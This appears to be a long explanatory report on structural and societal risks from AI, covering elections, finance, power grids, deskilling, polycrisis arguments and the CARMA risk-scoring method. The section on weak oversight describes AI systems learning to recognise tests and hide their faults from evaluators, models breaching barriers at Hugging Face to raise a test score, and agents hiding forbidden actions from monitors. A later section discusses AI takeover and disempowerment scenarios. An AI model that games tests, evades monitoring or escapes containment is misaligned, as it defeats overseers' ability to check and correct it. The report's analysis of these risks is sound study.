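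Small effects can decide a very close election. If one voter in 100 talked with a chatbot, and two in every 100 of those conversations changed a vote, one vote in 5,000 would change. In Florida in 2000, where about six million people voted, that would have been about 1,200 votes, more than twice George W. Bush's winning margin of 537. This assumes that only one side has a chatbot.

AI can weaken trust even when nobody makes a fake. If voters know that fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a true story as one of them. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation kept more support when the evidence was a written report, but the tactic mostly failed against video. Convincing AI video could make it work against real footage too, which would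 leave honest journalists with weaker evidence.

Institutions have also relied on writing being hard work. When a US agency asks for public comments on a proposed rule, a long, well-argued letter suggests its sender cares about the subject. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI breaks this connection even if every sender is real and every letter is honest. If 2,000 letters become 200,000 and each takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people.

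The removal test is hard to apply here. Organisations sent agencies floods of form letters long before chatbots, so agencies' limited reading time is an old weakness. But staff could recognise form letters and count them together. The largely new danger is that 200,000 different, thoughtful letters may no longer show what the public thinks, now that chatbots can write them.

### Many institutions, one model

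AI has created a new weakness in finance by making it possible for banks to all depend on the same few AI models. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (2024) found that 75% of the firms they surveyed already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all model suppliers that firms named, and the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of all cloud suppliers named. Nearly half of the firms said that they only partly understood the AI they used.

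Banks that use the same AI model can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose there are 20 banks, each with its own model, and every model has a 5% chance each year of badly misjudging a type of loan. On average, one bank gets into trouble each year, and the others can lend to its customers or buy it. If all 20 use the same model, the average is still one bank a year, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference. But all 20 banks would get into trouble in the same year, about once every 20 years.

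The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) warns in *Financial Stability in Focus* that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risk and misprice credit. It compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders collectively underestimated the risk of their loans. Lenders made that mistake without AI, but AI has created a new way to make it. This may be harder to notice, because two banks can buy different products without knowing that both are built on the same model.

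Shared models also have advantages. A large supplier can afford better testing than 20 small banks, and can correct a flaw for all of them at once. Forcing each bank to build its own model could produce 20 worse ones. It would be more practical for regulators to find out which models the banks' products rely on, and to make sure that the most important services can continue without them.

That information is still patchy. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. None of these reports shows that a shared AI model has caused a financial crisis. The regulators have identified a concentration that could make one worse, which is a good reason to collect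 data, but they have not yet measured the risk.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Power grids fail when supply and demand get too far out of balance. Operators usually worry about losing a power station, but *Incident Review: Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) describes an event in northern Virginia in which customers suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published the review.

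At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage power line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres have batteries that take over during a dip. Many also have a counter that switches the centre to backup power if three dips occur within a minute, and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts in total, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, disconnected from the grid at almost the same time.

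Electricity supply then exceeded demand, so the grid's frequency and voltage rose. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz, slightly above the normal 60, and recovered within minutes. Operators had to disconnect equipment to bring the voltage down. Nobody lost power, but NERC warned that the danger would increase as data centres grew. If enough of them disconnected at once, the surplus could make power stations shut down to avoid damage, which could leave the grid short of electricity.

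Each data centre had protected itself sensibly. Customers would not accept helping the grid as an excuse for losing their data, so engineers had good reason to disconnect early. As with the trading programs in the flash crash, the problem came from their combined behaviour.

This case doesn't clearly pass the removal test, though it is often presented as a danger from AI. Northern Virginia already had the world's largest cluster of data centres before chatbots became popular, and those centres also store photographs, run websites and process payments. They could have disconnected from the grid at the same time even if nobody had invented ChatGPT. AI makes the weakness worse by increasing the number and size of data centres.

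Training large AI models creates a new problem for the grid. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and then start again. Ordinary data centres serve many unrelated customers, whose peaks and pauses mostly cancel out. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the pauses in training make a data centre's power use swing up and down, and that swings at the wrong frequency could damage grid equipment. It proposes smoothing the swings with software, batteries and changes to the chips.

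In September 2025, NERC issued a formal alert recommending how grid companies should study, connect and operate large new loads. The most direct remedy for the Virginia problem is to require data centres to stay connected through brief dips, as many grids already require of wind and solar farms. Staggering reconnection also helps, since 1,500 megawatts of demand returning in the same second would disturb the grid again.

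### Skills that people lose or never learn

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose a skill through using AI comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that could turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help spot these growths. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found growths in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

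That means doctors found growths in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000. However, the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed. During the later period, doctors found growths in 25.3% of the patients they examined *with* AI, also below the original 28.4%. Unless the AI was making doctors worse, something else had probably changed too, such as their workload or the kind of patients they saw. The study is a reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

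Randomized experiments give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

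Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming tool. Developers who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the tool afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The assistant did not make them significantly faster.

These experiments measure skills that people failed to learn, which could matter more for society than skills they lost. A doctor whose skills have faded can practise for a few weeks to recover them. But if a hospital's youngest doctors have never worked without AI, there may be nobody left to teach them how once the older doctors retire. The Federation of American Scientists describes a feedback loop in which relying on AI weakens people's abilities, which makes them rely on AI even more.

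Losing a skill can still be worth it. Suppose a hospital's doctors made 20 dosing errors a month before it introduced an AI assistant. They now make 10 a month with the assistant, but would make 40 without it. If the assistant is down for one day a month, the hospital averages about 11 errors a month, down from 20. If a cyberattack disables the assistant for three months, the doctors make 120 errors in that time, when they would have made 60 before the hospital introduced it. Whether the assistant is worthwhile depends on how long the worst outage might last and whether every other hospital would lose the assistant on the same day.

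AI safety researchers have paid little attention to threats to thinking and mental health. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025. Only ten concerned these threats, and the search found none on deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies have little commercial reason to study such harm, and that it is harder to identify than a toxic sentence. The search probably overstates the neglect, since researchers in medicine and education publish elsewhere, but those researchers seldom decide how an AI assistant is designed.

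### When weak oversight creates a threat

The Federation argues that with highly autonomous AI, a vulnerability may create a threat rather than just expose society to an existing one. For example, poor oversight could allow an AI system to develop and pursue aims that conflict with what people want.

According to the Federation, this could happen through weaknesses at three stages:

- Training: developers reward a measurable substitute for what they want, such as answers that reviewers like, and the system learns to please reviewers instead of being accurate.
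- Evaluation: the system learns to recognise tests and to hide its faults from the people checking it.
- Deployment: the operator gives the system passwords, tools and access to important equipment, so its faults can do real damage.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits parts of this argument well, because OpenAI's models were trying to get a high test score and no outside criminal was involved. The models would have posed no threat to Hugging Face if the barriers around them had held.

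But the incident supports only the milder version of the argument, because there is no sign that the models had a lasting plan. In the Federation's worst case, an AI system hides its aims for a long time and plants backdoors in critical systems for later use. The Federation acknowledges that researchers disagree about the evidence for AI as an independent threat. Many demonstrations take place in artificial settings, and a model that can behave badly under special conditions isn't necessarily likely to do so in ordinary use.

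Weak oversight can turn people into threats too. In the 1990s, the British bank Barings let Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, both make trades and supervise the office that recorded them. Leeson used this to hide his losses, which reached more than £800 million and destroyed the bank in 1995. Better supervision would probably have stopped him while the losses were still small. Under the removal test, the danger of a trusted insider is an old weakness that AI amplifies. A company can run thousands of copies of one AI system, all with the same fault.

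If weak oversight produces threats, better oversight prevents more incidents than the usual formula suggests. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt something forbidden 20 times a year and one attempt in ten succeeds, causing two incidents a year. Better monitoring halves the share of attempts that succeed, which would reduce this to one incident a year if the number of attempts stayed the same. But if monitoring during training also leads the agents to make half as many attempts, there would be one incident every two years.

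The calculation can also go wrong in the other direction if agents learn to hide forbidden actions instead of avoiding them. The company will then record fewer attempts while the real number stays the same or rises. A power company that gives an AI agent control of its equipment therefore shouldn't rely on a clean record alone. It should also limit what the agent's passwords would let it do if it misbehaved, just as a bank shouldn't let even its most trusted trader keep the books.

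## Whether separate harms can add up to a catastrophe

A society can usually recover from a week-long power grid failure, a bank collapse or an election result that half the country rejects, though each can do serious harm. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI could cause several such harms at once, and that together they could damage humanity permanently. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse.

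The argument has three premises:

- AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
- Together, these harms do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse of civilisation or a dictatorship would also count if humanity could never recover from it.

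Bales starts from a world that is still fairly familiar, in which many governments and companies hold power and none can ignore all the others. Change speeds up, but people can still follow it, at least with the help of AI tools. AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. AI agents are common, but none has a goal so unlimited that it would conquer the world to achieve it. These assumptions set aside the best-known story of AI catastrophe, in which one superintelligent system suddenly takes over.

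Bales argues only that each premise is plausible enough to deserve more study, and compares the exercise to NASA engineers studying how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will. As with the links of a risk pathway, three plausible premises can still lead to an unlikely conclusion. If the premises had invented chances of 90%, 50% and 2%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true, the chance of all three would be 0.9%. A polycrisis catastrophe would then be unlikely, but few governments would want to ignore a 0.9% chance of losing humanity's future.

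### Several harms at once

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Bales discusses misuse (cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons), accidents, and economic changes such as lower wages and greater concentration of wealth and power. Some of the evidence has become stronger since Bales finished the paper in February 2025. The paper describes language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary, but AI agents have since hacked Taiwan's government.

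The economic harms are less certain. AI can replace workers, but it can also make them more productive or create new kinds of work. Bales allows for both a lasting fall in wages and a temporary one while people learn new skills.

Anyone could inflate the number of harms by dividing them up, for example by counting Monday's disinformation separately from Tuesday's. Bales acknowledges this and asks only that the divisions be natural and useful. A more important problem is that the paper deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits. Suppose AI helps attackers break into 40 more hospitals a year and helps other hospitals prevent 60 break-ins. The first premise would still be true, because AI caused 40 break-ins, but there would be 20 fewer break-ins overall. The third premise concerns the total damage, so it depends on the harm left after subtracting the benefits.

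### Do the harms multiply?

Some harms could make others worse by weakening society's ability to respond to any challenge. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

- Unrest: unemployment and inequality leave people alienated, and ambitious people who can't join the elite try to overthrow it. The government then has less capacity to deal with anything else.
- Exhaustion: responding to one harm uses up the money, staff and patience needed for the next.
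- Insulated elites: people who can afford private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix public problems.
- Bad information: people believe false claims or distrust true ones, so they can't agree on what to do.

An example with invented numbers shows how the last of these could multiply harm. A country of 10 million people has a vaccine that fully protects against a dangerous disease. AI-generated disinformation damages trust in health officials, and the vaccination rate falls from 80% to 60%. Even without an outbreak, the loss of trust causes 200 deaths a year, because people also ignore other medical advice. Then 100 infected travellers arrive in the country.

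If nobody were vaccinated, each infected person would infect three others. With 80% vaccinated, each infects an average of 0.6, so the outbreak dies out after about 250 cases. With 60% vaccinated, each infects 1.2, so the outbreak grows until it runs short of people to infect. In a standard epidemic model, the share *a* of unvaccinated people who eventually catch the disease satisfies *a* = 1 − e^(−1.2*a*), which gives about 31%, or 1.25 million people. If 1% of cases are fatal, the extra deaths are:

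| | No outbreak | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust intact** | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| **Trust lost** | 200 | About 12,700 |

Separately, the two harms would cause just over 200 deaths. Together they cause more than 60 times as many.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. If vaccination had fallen by the same 20 percentage points, but from 90% to 70%, each case would have infected 0.9 others and the outbreak would have ended after about 1,000 cases. The loss of trust would have added fewer than nine deaths from the disease. Harms are therefore most likely to multiply where a society has little margin of safety, and an assessor can often measure that margin before anything goes wrong.

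The origin of the epidemic also matters. If someone used AI to make the virus, both harms come from AI, as the second premise requires. If the virus is natural, AI has made society more vulnerable to an old danger. Bales mentions this second possibility separately, and it may be more realistic, since epidemics happen without AI.

To show that lost trust and epidemics multiply each other's harm, researchers could compare regions with neither problem, only lost trust, only an epidemic, and both. The harms multiply if having both problems raises deaths by more than the sum of their separate effects. But regions with little trust may also have worse hospitals, and a badly handled epidemic can itself destroy trust. Researchers would have more convincing evidence if they found a scandal that reduced trust in some regions shortly before an outbreak, then checked whether vaccination fell there and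 whether deaths rose as a result.

Bales offers no such measurement. The paper relies on historical theories about inequality and unrest, and on cases such as Covid, which at its peaks left the UK's health system with little spare capacity. That is decent evidence that a large crisis can exhaust institutions, but it does not show that AI will cause crises that large.

### When is the damage existential?

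Damage can be enormous and last for generations without being existential. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century, and the population took well over a century to recover. A polycrisis that killed a billion people would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

The third premise therefore needs something that would make the damage permanent. Bales suggests three possibilities, dropping the starting assumptions where necessary:

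- A few people, companies or countries gain extreme power and use autonomous armies and surveillance to keep it.
- People gradually hand most important decisions to AI systems, because anyone who refuses falls behind. The systems serve narrow interests or pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing, and nobody manages to take control back.
- AI systems seize power from a society that is too divided and exhausted to stop them.

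The first possibility is hard to reconcile with the second premise, because unrest and exhaustion weaken governments and a permanent dictatorship has to be strong. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that weakness could open the way for a coup. Both could happen, but each adds another step to the argument.

The gradual handover of decisions explains permanence better, because weak institutions would struggle to reverse it. But Bales acknowledges that it could happen without a polycrisis. An AI takeover would still require AI systems that sought power, so the polycrisis would mainly make them more likely to succeed.

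The answer also depends on what counts as losing humanity's potential. If AI systems ran the world and most people led tolerable but limited lives forever, Bales would call the loss of a much better future existential, but someone who reserves that word for extinction would not.

### Four accounts of what accumulates

Other researchers have also described how AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers its collapse. Kilian uses "structural risk" for the ways AI and society change each other. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could slowly lose influence over the systems that run society. The four accounts differ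 on what builds up and whether anything has to break:

| Account | What accumulates | Is a single failure needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Polycrisis (Bales) | Harms that weaken society's response to other harms | No |
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Disruptions that wear down society's resilience | Yes, as a trigger |
| Structural risk (Kilian) | Changes in trust, power and incentives | No, though these changes can lead to accidents and attacks |
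| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state | No |

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and disinformation has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

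According to Kasirzadeh, a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. The scenario doesn't test this theory very well, because blackouts across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A clearer illustration would compare the effects of the same small blackout on two societies, a resilient one that recovered within a week and a fragile one that fell apart.

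Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, citing Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from Covid.

GovAI's earlier *Thinking About Risks From AI* argued that analysts who looked only for misuse and accidents would miss structural risks, which arise from how AI shapes its surroundings, for instance by destabilising nuclear deterrence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's aims or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Harm from a race in which AI companies skip safety tests to get ahead of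 each other is structural in this sense, because persuading one company to slow down would not end the race. The shortage caused by an assistant that recommends the same antibiotic to 200 hospitals would not count as structural, because the assistant's supplier could prevent it by changing the assistant.

Kilian divides structural risks into those that begin with social conditions, those that begin with an AI system, and those in which the two reinforce each other. In one example of the third kind, distrust leads a country to put untested AI into its weapons, which makes its rivals more distrustful and leads them to do the same. The account is broad enough to cover almost any AI risk, so it is more useful for suggesting causes than for predicting outcomes. Some of its evidence is also thin. Kilian reports that social media is "widely believed" to have contributed to the Brexit referendum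 result, which is weak evidence that it did.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the four to notice because everything could appear to be working. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and the government got 80% of its revenue from a few AI companies instead, it would have more reason to please those companies. Workers would lose influence even though nobody had attacked the government and no service had stopped. Kulveit and colleagues argue that existing trends and incentives could cause such a loss of influence without any single transformative advance in AI.

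*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* combines two of these accounts. It defines gradual loss of control as disruptions that build up until a critical event, as in accumulative risk, but illustrates it with gradual disempowerment. An assessor would need to look for different signs of each. Accumulative risk should show up as slower recovery from blackouts and market crashes. A decade without a crisis would be only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, so the assessor would have to check how much governments still depend on their citizens and which decisions people could still reverse.

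### Societies push back and adapt

People who see AI taking their jobs or their influence are likely to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes risks worse. Strikes, lawsuits, elections and protests could slow or reverse the process.

This is a serious gap, although Jedlička slightly overstates it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance. But their resistance adds to the danger by leading the government to watch them more closely.

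Resistance can also do damage. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the AI arrives. Similarly, customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A society might therefore avoid gradual disempowerment and still suffer a violent conflict over it.

Harms can also weaken each other. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation, which prevents other harms. A hospital that starts keeping paper records after a cyberattack is also better prepared for a faulty update. Bales expects harmful interactions to outweigh helpful ones in scenarios where things go badly wrong. That is reasonable as a description of those scenarios, but it is little evidence of how likely they are, since they are by definition the cases in which the helpful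 interactions weren't enough.

AI can also strengthen society's defences. It might detect an outbreak from hospital records a week earlier, or help doctors answer patients' doubts about a vaccine. So far, AI has found many software flaws before attackers did, but people have been slow to repair them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes adaptation as a cycle with three steps: identify and assess the risks, do the same for possible responses, then carry out the best responses and measure whether they work. It defines resilience as society's capacity to keep going through this cycle. In the vaccine example, officials would notice that vaccination rates were falling, compare ways to restore trust (such as asking family doctors to call their patients), use the best ones, and check whether rates rose again.

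The UK AI Security Institute's research on overreliance mostly helps with the first step, which is finding where it exists. Finding that a power grid depends too much on AI is useful only if someone then pays for a backup and tests it.

A polycrisis could interfere with every step of the cycle by which societies adapt. Disinformation makes risks harder to identify, insulated elites may not support a response, and exhausted institutions can't carry it out. The dispute is over whether societies would keep their ability to adapt, so it isn't enough to reply that they do adapt.

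Suppose a country's institutions can resolve 10 serious problems a year and 8 new ones appear, so they keep up. If AI raises the number of new problems to 12 and exhaustion cuts the institutions' capacity to 9, they fall behind by 3 problems a year, and the backlog exhausts them further. If AI tools instead raise their capacity to 15, they can resolve all 12 and work through any backlog. Neither Bales nor the critics have data showing which outcome is more likely.

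### How much time is there to adapt?

Adaptation is easier if AI changes society slowly. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity and the internet more than a separate, superintelligent species. They expect gradual change mainly because people and organisations take time to alter how they work, however quickly AI improves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

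*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) states more clearly what could overturn this view. It defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

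Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, to study both AI progress and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely only on aligning models or restricting access to them. They argue that resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, "must become central", and they also want serious reforms of existing institutions. This is mostly a change of emphasis, since the original essay already compared AI to electricity, but it makes their position less reassuring than the word "normal" suggests.

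Their opponents expect much faster change. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarises the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, soon surpass the most capable people at almost every mental task, and perhaps compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a law that took five years to pass would come after as much change as 50 years used to bring.

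There are signs that AI research is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, and Anthropic benefits from appearing to be ahead, but investors could hold it responsible for a misleading statement. Kapoor and colleagues offer contrary evidence from their own tests, in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is necessary because results from a few months ago may already be out of date.

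*ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection, which is that AI may not be like earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. Electricity took decades to transform factories, but unlike AI, it could not make decisions about how to run them.

The argument about speed matters less to the polycrisis argument than it may seem. Bales assumes that people can follow the pace of change, but expects harm because they fail to adapt anyway. Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, so bottlenecks might delay it without preventing it. If AI compressed a century of change into a decade, people might not be able to follow it. That would be more alarming, but it would require a different argument from Bales's.

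Bottlenecks may also slow defenders more than attackers. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators before using it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug trials, which can take years however quickly AI discovers a drug, and want researchers to study how to make testing faster. A government that worked out how to shorten vaccine trials safely before the next epidemic would be better prepared for it, whether the virus emerged naturally, leaked from a laboratory or was released by terrorists.

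## Estimating how likely and how severe the harms are

A government that can afford faster vaccine trials or spare transformers, but not both, needs some idea of how likely an epidemic and a long blackout are, and how much damage each would do. In CARMA's method, assessors rate each scenario's severity and likelihood on separate scales, then use a table to convert the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

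### The two scales

Wisakanto and colleagues define six levels of severity:

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | CARMA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
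| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The gaps between levels widen towards the top because CARMA expects some harms from AI to cascade. To set the upper limit of each level, Wisakanto and colleagues multiplied consecutive numbers from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The first level ends at 21, rounded to 20. The second ends at 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700, and the third at 21 × 34 × 55 = 39,270, or about 40,000. Fibonacci numbers have no special connection with disasters, and the team picked a starting point that gave practical levels.

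At most levels, $10 million of damage counts the same as one death. The fourth level instead equates 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million per death. The $40 billion figure is probably a mistake for $400 billion. An assessor who takes it literally will rate a $50 billion loss as "Devastating" instead of "Severe".

The likelihood scale has nine levels. Levels 8 to 1 each cover a tenfold range, from "at least 1 in 10" down to "at least 1 in 100 million". Level 0 is for events less likely than 1 in a trillion, such as someone building a perpetual motion machine. No level covers likelihoods between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

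CARMA gives everyday examples to help assessors picture small probabilities, but some are listed at the wrong probability level. Four of a kind in poker (1 in 4,165) and a straight flush (roughly 1 in 70,000) are each listed at the other's level. Rolling a double six three times in a row has a chance of 1 in 46,656, but it is listed as an example of chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

### From two ratings to a report card

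This table gives the risk level for each combination:

| Likelihood level | Chance, at least | Marginal | Tragic | Severe | Devastating | Extreme | Globally catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
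| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scales are combined so that a likely plane crash and a very unlikely world war can both score 5. But each cell covers a wide range of risks. A "Severe" harm at likelihood level 6 could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of 700 deaths (an average of 0.7 deaths) or a nearly 1 in 100 chance of almost 40,000 deaths (an average of about 400). At the top of the table, a 2% chance of killing 500 million people gets the same 9 as a 90% chance.

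After the assessors rate their scenarios, the workbook produces a report card showing the highest risk level overall and for each group of the AI system's aspects, such as its reasoning. The report card also sorts the results by the six dimensions of society, such as governance and public health. A separate table shows how many scenarios fell into each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the assessors' reasons.

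### A worked example

Suppose an assessment covers the next five years. In one scenario, criminals use an AI system to attack power stations, and the winter blackout that follows kills at least 700 people. CARMA's simplified formula for such a scenario has three steps:

*P*(harmful scenario) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse, if it exists) × *P*(harm, if there is misuse)

The assessor estimates a 0.5 chance that the system can plan such an attack, a 0.1 chance that criminals will use it to carry one out if it can, and a 0.02 chance that the attack will then cause the deadly blackout. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

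That is exactly the lower limit of likelihood level 6 in CARMA's table (1 in 1,000), so a "Severe" harm has a risk level of 5. If the assessor had put the last step at 0.019 instead of 0.02, the scenario would have been at likelihood level 5, with a risk level of 4. Nobody can tell a 1.9% chance from a 2% chance in a case like this, so readers shouldn't give much weight to a difference of one level.

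A more serious error is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose the assessor took the 2% from the success rate of everyone who attacks power stations. Criminals who can get round an AI system's safeguards are probably more skilled than most, and might succeed 20% of the time. The chance of the whole scenario would then be 1 in 100, ten times the first estimate, and the risk level would be 6. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider such dependencies, but that is hard to do without data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists such dependencies among the main obstacles to putting numbers on AI risk, along with the lack of historical records and realistic tests.

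Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the assessor had cautiously tripled every estimate, the true chances would be about 0.17, 0.033 and 0.0067, which combine to 1 in 27,000. The assessor would have overstated the overall chance by a factor of 27, and the risk level should have been 3. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but cautious estimates all err in the same direction. It is safer to estimate each step as accurately as possible and add a single margin of safety at the end.

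### What the highest score hides

Suppose an AI system could cause a "Severe" harm in thirty unrelated ways, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Each scenario has a risk level of 6, but a 26% chance of the same harm would have a risk level of 7. The report card still shows 6, as it would for a system with only one of these scenarios.

The table that counts scenarios would show all thirty, so a careful reader could notice the problem, but they would also need to know whether the scenarios were independent. If all thirty depended on the same flaw and always happened together, the chance of at least one would still be only 1%.

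Reporting the maximum also lets assessors lower a score without making anything safer. They could split a scenario with a 1% chance into ten variants with a 0.1% chance each, all targeting different power stations. Each variant would then score 5 instead of 6.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a similar problem with frequent, minor harms, which look unlikely in any one conversation but add up across a population. If each of a chatbot's medical answers had a one in a million chance of causing a death, the risk level for a single answer would be 0. But if people asked it 100 million medical questions a year, it would cause about 100 deaths a year, and the risk level would be 5. CARMA's main instructions avoid this mistake by having assessors estimate the chance of harm over the whole assessment period. However, its notes on the likelihood scale refer to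 the chance "per attempt", which could mislead an assessor.

### Wide bands and high estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands because nobody has failure rates for disasters that AI has not yet caused. An estimate such as "0.13%" would be more precise than anyone can justify. Assessors using wide bands also don't have to work out a separate margin of error for every estimate. The team acknowledges that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, so it is doubtful whether assessors can reliably choose between "1 in a million" and "1 in 10 million".

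Wisakanto and colleagues also prefer high estimates. If members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest well-argued estimate to avoid understating the danger. The report card shows the highest risk level of any scenario because an average could hide the worst result. For example, one scenario at level 8 and nine at level 1 average only 1.7. For the largest disasters, even a rough estimate can justify precautions, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 500 million people means 50,000 expected deaths.

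These reasons are good ones for a first scan, when missing a danger is worse than checking a false alarm, but they are weaker when a government has to divide a budget. A ministry that spends its money on a scenario overestimated 27-fold may have none left for a more likely one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* illustrates the choice with the example of a chatbot that might lead a user to self-harm. A cautious regulator could use the top of the plausible range, while one who wanted to avoid unnecessary rules could use the bottom.

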